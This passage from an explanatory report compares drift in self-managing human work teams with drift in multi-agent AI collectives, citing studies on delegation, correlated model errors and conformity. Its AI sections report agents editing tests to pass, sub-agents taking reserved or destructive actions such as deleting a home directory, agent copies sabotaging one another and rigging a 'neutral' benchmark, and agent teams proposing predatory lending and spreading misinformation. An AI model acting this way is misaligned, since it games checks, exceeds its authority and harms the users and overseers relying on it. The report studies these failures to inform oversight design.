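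At first the teams made decisions by talking. When a shipment was at risk, for example, members discussed whether to stay late, and they stayed because they had agreed that the customer should get the order on time. As the company grew, the teams took in many new workers, often on temporary contracts, who had not been part of those discussions. Longer-serving members told the newcomers what a good team member did. Commitment came to mean, among other things, arriving on time. One team warned people who were often late that they would lose their jobs after the third time if they didn't correct it. Over the next few years, the teams turned more of these expectations into formal, written rules.

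One worker told Barker that he felt more closely watched by his team than he had by his old supervisor, who might have overlooked a few minutes' lateness and was sometimes out of the room. His teammates were always there and tolerated no lateness.

Barker learned this by visiting the factory over a long period and interviewing the people who worked there. Management's usual figures would probably not have revealed a problem, because a team that punishes lateness will be punctual. He argued that the teams' control was stronger than the bureaucratic control it had replaced, and harder for workers to resist because they had made the rules themselves.

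It is debatable whether this was drift from management's aims. The managers wanted commitment, and in many ways they got it. But they had left the methods open so that teams could use their judgement, and the teams made rules that left less room for it. For example, a rule that counts minutes late treats a worker with a sick child the same as one who doesn't care about the job. Barker observed only one company, during rapid growth, so his study can't show how often this happens.

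The managers could have limited the penalties a team could impose, or let members appeal to someone outside the team. They could also have required teams to reconsider each rule after a few months, while members still remembered what it was for. Slower hiring would have given newcomers more time to learn the reasons for the rules. A better-worded statement of values probably would not have helped much, because newcomers need to know what "commitment" requires in their daily work, and they learn this from their colleagues if management doesn't tell them.

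### When trust replaced checking

Members of ISE's teams watched one another too closely, but teammates can also watch one another too little. Claus Langfred tested this in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004), a study of 71 self-managing teams of MBA students. He measured how much members trusted one another, how much they monitored one another's work, and how independently each could work.

Teams whose members trusted one another more also monitored one another less. This did little harm where members worked closely together, presumably because they saw one another's work anyway. But where individuals had a lot of autonomy, teams that monitored less performed worse. So the teams at risk had both high trust and high individual autonomy, which many managers would take as signs of a good team.

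Such a team can drift from the overseer's aims even when every member shares them. Each member can reasonably believe that the others are competent and honest, and that checking their work would waste time and might offend them. Mistakes and misunderstandings then last longer because nobody is looking for them. Members have trouble noticing the problem because the lack of complaints seems to confirm their trust. Langfred found the pattern by comparing many teams, and it would have been hard to see from inside any one of them.

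The team members were students, who had less at stake than employees and worked together for a limited time. The study also measured existing differences in trust rather than creating them, so something else about the trusting teams may have contributed to their results. But the explanation is plausible, and Langfred tested its separate steps instead of only relating trust to results.

Trust can lead a team with the authority to redesign its own work to drop useful checks, but reducing trust isn't the remedy, because distrust can lose the team useful connections between members. In *The downside of self-management*, Langfred (2007) proposed that teams may unintentionally reorganise themselves inefficiently after a conflict. Members who trust one another less give each other less freedom and arrange the work so that they depend on one another less. The new arrangement can outlast the conflict,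 even though no manager chose it.

The most direct safeguard is a check that doesn't depend on how members feel about one another, such as a standing rule that a second person reads every document before a client sees it. Asking for a check doesn't accuse anyone if everyone's work gets the same one. An overseer can also divide the task so that each person has to use another's work. Choosing agreeable members or holding team-building days would not supply the missing check, and might make the problem worse. Rewarding the team for its results would supply it only if the results revealed errors soon enough for members to trace them.

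### Resentment at Rushton

The self-managing group at the Rushton coal mine in Pennsylvania did much of what its designers had hoped, but trouble came from outside the group. In 1973, the mine's president and the miners' union agreed to an experiment led by Eric Trist, who had studied the Durham miners. Trist, Gerald Susman and Grant Brown described the experiment in *An Experiment in Autonomous Working in an American Underground Coal Mine* (1977).

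The experiment began with 27 volunteers, who worked one section of the mine in three shifts of nine. They learned each other's jobs and directed production themselves, while their foremen concentrated on safety and training. The company paid everyone in the section the top rate, because everyone was responsible for all the work. Trist and his colleagues reported better safety and good relations within the section. Paul Goodman, who led an independent evaluation, was more cautious in *Assessing Organizational Change* (1979). He found improvements in safety practices and in the men's attitudes, but at most a small gain in productivity.

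Miners elsewhere at Rushton objected to the volunteers' pay. Some had spent years working up to the top rate, and now saw less experienced men receive it for joining the experiment. They also heard about meetings and training away from the coal face, and some thought the volunteers were getting special favours. When the company and union leaders proposed extending the system to the whole mine in August 1975, the union's members rejected it by 79 votes to 75. The company later continued with a modified programme, but it did not last.

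Much the same thing had happened on a smaller scale at Hawthorne. While the first relay experiment was still running, the researchers paid a second group of relay assemblers, who stayed on the ordinary shop floor, by their own group's output. The arrangement lasted nine weeks. Brannigan and Zwerman report that it caused so much friction with other workers that the foreman insisted on going back to the old method of payment.

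A different pay arrangement might have saved the Rushton scheme, since three more votes in favour would have changed the result. The company could have offered every miner a way to earn the top rate, for example by learning additional jobs, before it gave that rate to the volunteers. But the higher rate was part of the design, because it is hard to ask people to share all the work and then pay them differently. Reorganising the whole mine at once would have avoided the comparison between sections, but it would have put far more at risk on an untried idea. Changing how the 27 men worked together would not have met the objection of the miners in other sections.

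### Rivals at Topeka's headquarters

General Foods had more control over its pet-food plant in Topeka, Kansas, which opened in 1971 with a new workforce. Teams of roughly seven to 14 people assigned their own jobs, dealt with production problems and helped choose new members. They also did much of the maintenance and quality control usually done by separate departments, and workers earned more as they learned more jobs. Engineers had estimated that the plant would need 110 people, but it ran with about 70. Richard Walton of Harvard Business School, who had helped plan the plant, reported in 1972 that its overhead costs were a third lower than an older plant's.

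The comparison favoured Topeka, which had new equipment and could choose its workers from many applicants. But in *Work Innovations at Topeka: After Six Years* (1977), Walton found that the plant was still productive after the first enthusiasm had passed, and that most people there still thought well of it. He also found that openness and commitment had declined somewhat from their peak.

Some of the strain came from within the plant, where workers had to judge whether their teammates had mastered enough jobs to deserve a pay rise. This was uncomfortable and led to disputes about fairness. The plant's relationship with the rest of General Foods was a more serious problem. *Business Week* reported in 1977 that some managers and staff specialists saw the system as a threat because ordinary workers were doing work that specialists did elsewhere in the company. The managers who had started the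 plant left, and the company added more conventional management positions.

At Topeka, the erosion took years, and the plant's good results may have hidden it. A monthly report of costs and output would have given headquarters little reason to worry. Walton saw the change because he knew what the plant had been like at the start and went back to ask people about it.

A plant manager could have dealt with some of the internal strain, perhaps by giving all the teams the same skills test. Only senior executives could have settled who was responsible for quality control or hiring, or chosen new plant managers who understood the system. Albert Cherns's principle that pay and management should support the design applies here, but it is advice to those executives, and the teams had no authority over them.

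### When departing from the plan was reasonable

In all these cases the standard is what management intended, and management can be wrong. The target at Hawthorne was an engineer's estimate of what men could do, and the executives who worried about the 1939 book had learned that their managers might not know what a reasonable amount was. If the wiremen had met the target, some of them might have worked themselves out of a job, so their limit on output helped protect people who had little other protection. Although the company's rules mostly prohibited it, the wiremen also swapped jobs and helped one another, which probably made monotonous work more bearable and did little harm to anyone.

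Resistance of this kind is common. *Stretching the Iron Cage* describes in detail how informal resistance in a workplace limits an organisation's control. *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, by Allsop and Wray, reports that British coal miners kept a good deal of control over their work even as new payment systems and machines were introduced. They lost it when full automation brought surveillance systems that let managers see how the work was done. The miners' strong and lasting commitment was to their group. In South Yorkshire, that kind of loyalty had produced a better way of mining coal than the one management had designed.

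A departure from the plan may be an improvement, a fair defence of the members' interests, or a gain for some people at everyone else's expense. The unequal commissions at the beauty shops are hard to defend as resistance to management, because other members bore the cost. At Rushton and Topeka, the surrounding organisation's departure most needs defending, though even there the miners who voted against the scheme had an understandable complaint about pay.

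An overseer can tell these cases apart only by knowing that a group has departed from management's aims and why. In Durham, management knew why the composite teams were sending up more stone with the coal, and could have objected. The Hawthorne wiremen kept their limit out of the records with good reason, since they expected the company to use the information against them, but this left their managers no chance to reconsider the target or address the fear behind the limit.

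## Setting the goals of an agent collective

The wiremen at Hawthorne restricted their output because they had jobs and wages to protect. AI agents have neither, but a collective of them can still end up pursuing something other than what its overseer intended, even if every agent follows its instructions. This can happen because the overseer has to put the goal into words, a coordinating agent usually divides it, and each member then acts on its own share.

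### Putting an intention into words

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size, the budget and the deadline. A sensible shopper would fill in these gaps, but an agent may take the words literally.

The head of engineering in the earlier example wants the software to keep running, protect customers' data and stay easy to change. The goal "Close every bug report within seven days" covers part of the first aim and neither of the others. An agent could meet it by closing reports without fixing anything.

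Agents sometimes take such shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. Some agents passed by editing the tests, and others found subtler tricks. How often they cheated depended partly on the wording of the prompt and on their access to the tests.

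Armies have a similar problem, because a commander can't direct every unit during a battle. They usually handle this with a statement of the commander's intent, which the Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* describes as a very short account of what must be done and why. For example, a commander might order an officer to take a hill to cover the unit below. If the officer can't reach the hill, they can then look for another way to cover the unit.

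This works only if the officer draws the same conclusions from the reason as the commander would. In *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods report a simulation in which subordinate commanders matched their senior commander's intent in only 34% of situations, although the military has established methods for communicating it. The figure doesn't predict how well agents would do, since they can reread an order exactly but lack an officer's training. But it suggests that an overseer should check how agents interpret a goal before relying on it, for example by describing a dozen awkward situations and asking what they would do. This takes little effort, though the agents' answers would be an imperfect guide to their behaviour.

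### Dividing the goal among agents

When a coordinating agent divides a goal, it has to restate the goal, and limits are easier to leave out than tasks. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 ordinary office tasks, each of which combined work to do with actions that the user had reserved. In one, the agents had to check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved, although they had the tools to issue the payments too. Nobody tried to trick the agents, and their only reason to overstep was to finish the job.

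A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks, compared with 2.7% for teams with one level of supervising agents and 19.8% for teams with three levels. The deeper teams also had more members, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth. But the records of the runs show that when agents handed off work, they passed on the goal but weakened or dropped the limit. This is likely because a worker can't start without knowing its task, so somebody notices if the task is missing, but it can do the task without knowing about the limit.

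Xu and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to clean up one project folder. A sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent running with full access to the user's files, which the request had not authorised.

Information can also be lost when an agent reports back to the agent that gave it a task. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that sent another agent to the World Bank's website for a figure on economic growth. The site's policy on automated visitors stopped the second agent from opening the page. Unless the second agent reports the block, the coordinator gets no explanation for the missing figure and may plan its next step badly.

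*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes measuring such losses against the original mandate rather than by whether the task succeeded. In the office tasks, going from one level of supervisors to three raised the share of completed tasks by 4.6 percentage points, but the teams with three levels also exceeded their authority most often. An overseer who looked only at completion would have chosen those teams.

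Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Checking each action against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions in every model combination tested, and lowered completion by only 1.6 points overall. Passing a list of permissions down the chain, with each agent able to narrow it but not widen it, worked much worse, blocking up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required. An overseer should therefore keep the original wording of a goal available for checking actions, instead of relying on each agent to pass it on faithfully.

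Sometimes it is better to give one agent the whole goal than to divide it. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that splitting work tends to help when the parts are mostly independent, while one agent often does better on tightly connected work. For example, fixing 50 unrelated bugs suits a team, but redesigning how the software stores customer records may not.

### Rewarding what can be counted

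Even a goal that reaches an agent intact can distort its work if it covers only the measurable part. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out when this happens to employees. It starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure.

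In their model, a worker divides time between an activity that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The worker will put in a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide them, so the employer can ask for a sensible balance. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured activity, the worker moves every hour to it, because that work is no harder and earns more money. If the unmeasured activity is essential, the job is then worth nothing to the employer, so the best bonus is zero even if the measurement is good.

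Suppose a programmer divides the day between closing bug reports, which the employer counts, and keeping the code easy to change, which the employer can't measure. The value of the work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The programmer works eight hours on a fixed wage and 12 with a bonus.

| Arrangement | Hours closing reports | Hours on upkeep | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
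| One programmer, fixed wage | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| One programmer, bonus for each report | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two programmers, both on a fixed wage | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Two programmers, bonus only for the one closing reports | 12 | 8 | 96 |

These values leave out wages and the strain of longer hours. Multiplying also makes the result extreme, because code rarely becomes worthless as soon as upkeep stops. With a less extreme formula, a small bonus might help. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general result still applies: the harder it is to measure some of the activities competing for a worker's attention, the weaker the rewards for the measurable ones should be.

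The last row illustrates their advice to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the other tasks. Some tasks can't be split this way. For example, whoever fixes a bug also decides how cleanly to fix it. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, uses a related model to argue that firms narrow jobs to stop workers gaming the measures, and have less reason to do so when moral standards motivate the workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that when employers can't reward the activity they want, they can restrict the activities that compete with it, which the two argue explains much of the rigidity of bureaucracies.

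AI agents don't earn bonuses, and those in *ImpossibleBench* that edited their tests earned nothing by it, so the model applies to them only by analogy. The nearest equivalents are a numerical target in their instructions and the scores that developers rewarded during training. An agent has limited time and computation, and either influence could lead it to devote them to whatever is measured. Removing the target may help less than removing a bonus does, because the overseer can't remove the effects of training.

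### Three copies with incompatible goals

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, each agent had a clear goal, but the goals were incompatible. The researchers started three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. They told one copy to migrate a shared program from Python to Rust, another to migrate it to Go, and the third to migrate it to TypeScript. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model.

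All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage those agents. They locked one another out of accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised hostile code as harmless or as somebody else's. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, although in some of them an agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

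A truce is better than sabotage, but it could not give every user what they wanted, because at most one of them could have the shared program in the language they had asked for. The agents could not resolve this, so the right course was to stop and tell the people involved. In many of the successful episodes, they removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by testing which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, concludes that the agents made peace but failed to do what their users had delegated to them. A user might have chosen Go because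 the company's programmers know it, which a speed test would not measure. The 98% figure includes both kinds of truce, so it measures how often the agents stopped fighting, not how often they returned the decision to a person.

The commentary also points out that the researchers arranged the conflict and gave the agents the administrative access they used against one another. The experiment can't show how common such conflicts are, and it covered only Claude models. But Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use, and incompatible goals are easy to create by accident. One agent might have instructions to speed up the software by keeping copies of customer records close at hand, while another has instructions to delete every copy it finds. With 100 agents that have separate goals, there are 4,950 pairs to check.

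The Modern War Institute advises ranking priorities strictly, because an order to take a hill and lose no soldiers contains two aims that can conflict. If the overseer derives all the agents' goals from one ranked list, two agents whose goals conflict can check which aim comes first. They would still need to recognise that their instructions caused the conflict, which the agents in the experiment were slow to do.

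### Teams that behaved worse than one agent

A shared goal doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with a single agent that used the same model, on 12 tasks in which a business aim conflicted with an ethical one. In ten of them, based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Its agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and emailed one another. In the other two tasks, a software team wrote a program.

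In one scenario, a bank wanted higher profits from lending, and its most profitable customers included poorer households that often refinanced their loans or paid late fees. A single agent using Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and suggested services to improve their finances. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and sending them automatic refinancing offers, with paperwork to defend the policy to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

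AI graders scored the proposals for ethics, using principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Teams scored lower than single agents. About 78% of that gap remained when the researchers removed refusals, which earned full marks for ethics and were more common among single agents. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical.

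The news task shows more directly how a team can lose part of its goal. The instructions asked for a program that would recommend 50 articles, attract at least five million views and keep misinformation below 5%. The researchers had made false articles more popular, so no program could meet both the view target and the misinformation limit. In one pair of runs, 20% of the single agent's recommendations were misinformation, and they drew 2.7 million views. For the team, 88% were misinformation, and they drew 4.1 million views. One team member had written documentation that listed reducing misinformation as an aim, while another had written code that ranked misinformation higher. Even the single agent missed the 5% limit by a wide margin. An overseer should expect this after asking for two incompatible things without saying which matters more.

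### Whether divided roles explain it

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of work. In their transcripts, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. A single agent worked on the whole problem. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an experiment with a similar result, in which agents that kept closely to their job descriptions led the group astray, while a single agent given the same scenario did not drift.

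Division can't be the whole explanation, though, because some agents had the relevant information and their teams failed to act on it. In the consultancy, some agents noticed the problem and said so by email, but others ignored them and then left them out of later messages. In the software team, one agent approved a colleague's plan that favoured misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

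The choice of model also mattered. When the researchers repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap in the consultancy fell from 0.48 to 0.05, even though the agents had the same kind of roles. The gap almost vanished in a task about treating hospital patients but stayed the same size in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, in GPT-4.1's case because the single agent scored badly too. All these models are now old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Size, roles and lines of communication made little difference across 90 consultancies that varied in them. This suggests that narrow roles alone didn't cause the problem, because teams with more specialists should then have done clearly worse.

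Being a subordinate may itself change how an agent behaves. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that several models complied with harmful requests more readily when another agent passed them on, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less harm in a team than alone. But the delegating agents were under added pressure to complete the task, which may account for some of the difference. The subordinates also saw only the instructions passed to them, so it is hard to tell whether they complied out of obedience or because they lacked information.

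The most plausible reading is that dividing a goal among agents can cause part of it to be lost, and that whether this happens depends on the model and how objections are handled. A good test would keep the roles the same and give every agent the full goal, including its limits. *MasDrift* comes close by checking actions against the original request. Its results show that the original wording contained enough information to catch most violations, but because the check blocks actions, they don't show whether an agent given the full request would have refrained.

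### Broad goals, narrow goals and stopping rules

Hackman advised managers to set a team's direction and let the team choose its methods. For agents, the evidence supports only part of this advice. A broad goal such as "keep the software reliable, secure and easy to change" lets an agent weigh its aims against each other and adapt when conditions change. In *AIvilization v0*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let people give long-term objectives to agents in a simulated society, and the agents did the planning. Agents that split an objective into branches, such as education and trade, did much better on complex tasks than agents that didn't. However, each of those agents held all its branches and reconciled them itself, whereas nobody in the news team did the reconciling.

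A broad goal also permits bad methods. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents whose goal was profit colluded on prices. The principle of minimal critical specification covers this case, since it requires the designer to specify whatever is essential, including limits on methods. With agents, the designer must also make sure that every agent that could break those limits receives them.

Narrow goals are easier to check. For example, a test can show whether an agent has fixed a login fault. They also leave the agent less room to choose a harmful method. But the multitask model and the consultancy experiments both suggest that agents with narrow goals will neglect anything that isn't assigned to one of them. The overseer can assign data protection to one agent, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would assign upkeep and output to different workers. That agent also needs the power to block a release,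 or the other agents can ignore it, as the consultancy's agents ignored objections. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that delegating means assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work.

| Type of goal | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Keep the software reliable, secure and easy to change | Agents can adapt and weigh aims | Agents may choose a bad method or rank the aims wrongly |
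| Narrow | Fix the login fault by Friday | The overseer can check the result | Important aims may belong to nobody |
| With a stopping rule | Prepare the release, but ask before publishing it | A person decides the risky step | The rule may get lost, or produce too many questions |

An overseer can add a stopping rule to either a broad or a narrow goal. In the office tasks, single agents almost never took the reserved actions, so agents can follow such rules when they receive them directly. A rule for agents that are stuck seems especially useful. Anderson observes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident seem to have sought one another out mainly after getting stuck on their task. An instruction to report failure after two hours without progress would give an agent an acceptable way to end a task it can't complete honestly.

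Anderson also says that agents that hold firmly to their assigned goals are harder for other agents to lead astray, but may go to extremes to reach those goals and be harder for people to correct. No wording fully removes this difficulty. Under a stopping rule, agents are supposed to hold firm up to a certain point and then defer, but they may misjudge where that point is.

Questions also take the overseer's time. If the 100 software agents take 6,000 actions an hour and stop to ask about one in 1,000, a person has ten minutes for each question. If they ask about one in 50, the person has 30 seconds and is back to approving actions. The overseer therefore has to limit stopping rules to steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending data outside the company, and to conflicts between instructions that the agents have no authority to settle.

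## Choosing which agents, how many, and how alike

A goal can reach every agent intact and still fail if they all misread it in the same way. The risk is greatest if the head of engineering fills all 100 places with copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. This is also the easiest choice, since there is only one model to test. When the copies also influence one another, the group may settle on something that its members showed no sign of preferring when tested alone.

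### Why copies fail together

Suppose five agents check each software release for security holes and decide by majority vote, and each agent is wrong about 10% of releases. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 0.9% of releases. If they are always wrong about the same releases, the majority will be wrong on 10%, which is no better than using one agent.

Real groups fall in between. If half of each agent's errors come from cases that fool all five, and the other half are independent, the majority misjudges about 5.1% of releases. Voting removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so adding 1,000 more agents with the same blind spot could not bring the figure below 5%.

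Copies share blind spots because they come from the same training. They differ only in their instructions, what they have read since they started, and the random variation in the text they generate. Anthropic found that copies can make very similar choices as a result. When 30 agents using the same model began building a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to make something impressive, more than half wrote either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself.

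Duplicate story titles are harmless, but agents with identical habits can exhaust a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They started programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. But the 100 software agents would share a codebase and much of their instructions, so they would resemble the agents in the experiments more than most groups would.

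Anderson applies the same reasoning to misbehaviour. If something in a shared environment causes one copy to misbehave, it will probably affect other copies too, and the overseer may face dozens of misbehaving agents at once. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family (a line of related models).

### How much independence other models add

Models from different developers are less alike than copies, but not by as much as one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent voters the nine models were worth:

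effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. The result cannot exceed 1/r, so 100 models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.5.

The panel answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, and its best member alone answered 71.8% correctly. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. However, the difficulty of the questions explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

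Models also make similar errors in forecasting and law. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

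*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they had the same developer, the same underlying design or a similar size. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes coincided. An overseer who replaces weak models with strong ones will therefore see fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Most of the models in these studies are now old, and the correlations may have changed since.

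### What discussion does to a group's answers

Agents can lose some of their independence when they discuss a question. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies produced about as much variety as one agent. On arithmetic problems, 30 copies that read one another's answers produced only as much variety as 1.8 independent agents, compared with about six for 30 copies that revised without seeing any relevant answers from others.

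The copies often did better after a discussion, but on the arithmetic problems they improved about as much when the researchers showed them answers to unrelated questions. They seem to have gained from thinking again rather than from what the other copies had written. Most of these models were small, and larger ones may make better use of an argument. Discussion can also bring together facts that different agents hold. But an overseer who wants five independent opinions should collect them before the agents read each other's.

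Many of a group's choices, such as what to call a file or which of two equally good formats to use, have no right answer. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied such choices with a naming game. In each round, two agents paired at random each chose a letter from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

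Interactions between agents made one letter more likely to win, even when individual agents started with no favourite. Agents using Llama 3.1 70B, for example, were almost equally likely to start with Q or M. But an agent that tried M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45% of the time. This gave M an advantage that a test of the agents' first choices would not have shown.

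### How the size of the group matters

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the game to much larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Running thousands of models at once would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history and simulated groups from those probabilities. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model), using 11 pairs of words that earlier work had linked to social bias.

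In groups of 24, interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed others and created new ones. For example, single agents of all four models showed almost no preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups favoured "her", while GPT and Llama groups favoured "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs when small, and in every run when large enough. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also change which word a group favored. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay", so a trial with five agents would have misled anyone planning to use 50.

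In a small group, a few early coincidences can put either word ahead, and the other agents then copy it. In a large group, these coincidences mostly cancel out, leaving any tendency the agents share.

### When chance decides

Hidenori Tanaka's model of this process, in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), can be used to estimate which of the two will win. The model has N agents, each of which holds a probability for every available label. At each step, one randomly chosen agent speaks to another. The speaker draws m labels according to its own probabilities, and the listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards what it hears.

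Suppose software agents have to indent their code with either tabs or spaces, and each agent starts with a probability of 50% for each option. A speaker can't share these probabilities and has to name one option. Suppose it says "tabs". If α is 0.5, the listener's probability for tabs rises to 75%. That agent will probably say "tabs" when it speaks, and the next listener will take this as further evidence. Tanaka calls the process memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a population by chance. If agents could pass on their exact probabilities, a group that started evenly balanced would stay balanced.

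The number of conversations needed for agreement is proportional to mN²/α², where m is the message length, N is the number of agents, and α is how readily they change their minds. Doubling the group therefore quadruples the number of conversations. Agents agree sooner if they change their minds easily, and longer messages slow agreement because they convey the speaker's uncertainty more accurately.

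Now suppose speakers have a slight bias towards tabs, which multiplies the odds of their saying "tabs" by eʰ. If the group starts evenly balanced, the probability that it settles on tabs is approximately:

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α))

The outcome depends mostly on chance when the number of agents, N, is well below α/(mh), and mostly on the bias when N is well above it. For example, suppose α = 0.5, each message carries one label (m = 1), and the bias is so small that an undecided agent says "tabs" 50.5% of the time (h = 0.02). The changeover then comes at about 25 agents.

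| Agents in the group | Probability that tabs wins | Conversations needed, compared with five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1 |
| 25 | 73% | 25 times as many |
| 100 | 98% | 400 times as many |

If the 25 agents sent three labels at a time, the probability would rise from 73% to 95%. If each listener adopted whatever it last heard (α = 1), the probability would fall to 62%.

For the head of engineering, this means that five agents in a trial would seem to choose at random, while the full group of 100 would choose tabs almost every time because of a half-percentage-point lean towards them. This hardly matters for tabs, but it would matter if the agents leaned slightly towards recording more customer data than they needed.

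Tanaka tested the predictions with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. As predicted, the number of conversations before agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" reached different answers in different runs, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". The model is highly simplified because it assumes that any agent can meet any other, that all agents are copies, and that no answer is correct. Tanaka also had to fit α to the results, so the formula can't yet predict how a new group will behave without a trial. Still, the work shows that agreement alone is poor evidence that a group has reasoned its way to an answer.

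### When agents follow a majority

Tanaka's agents hear from one other agent at a time. If agents can see what the whole group thinks, the group's starting position can matter more than the agents' own preferences. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In a typical run, they told one of 50 agents what all the others thought, asked which opinion it supported, and repeated this with another agent chosen at random. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

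Two numbers described nearly all the agents' choices. One, here called c, is how strongly the agent conforms, and the other, b, is its bias towards one opinion. If s is the share of the group that holds the favoured opinion minus the share that opposes it, the probability that the agent supports it is:

½ [1 + tanh(c(s + b))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. With c = 2 and b = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the favoured opinion 60% of the time. If 95% of the group is against that opinion, the agent chooses it only 4% of the time, so the majority persists even though every member is biased towards the other side. With a stronger bias of b = 0.5, an agent facing the same majority chooses the favoured opinion 17% of the time, which is more than the 5% who already hold it, so support grows until that opinion wins.

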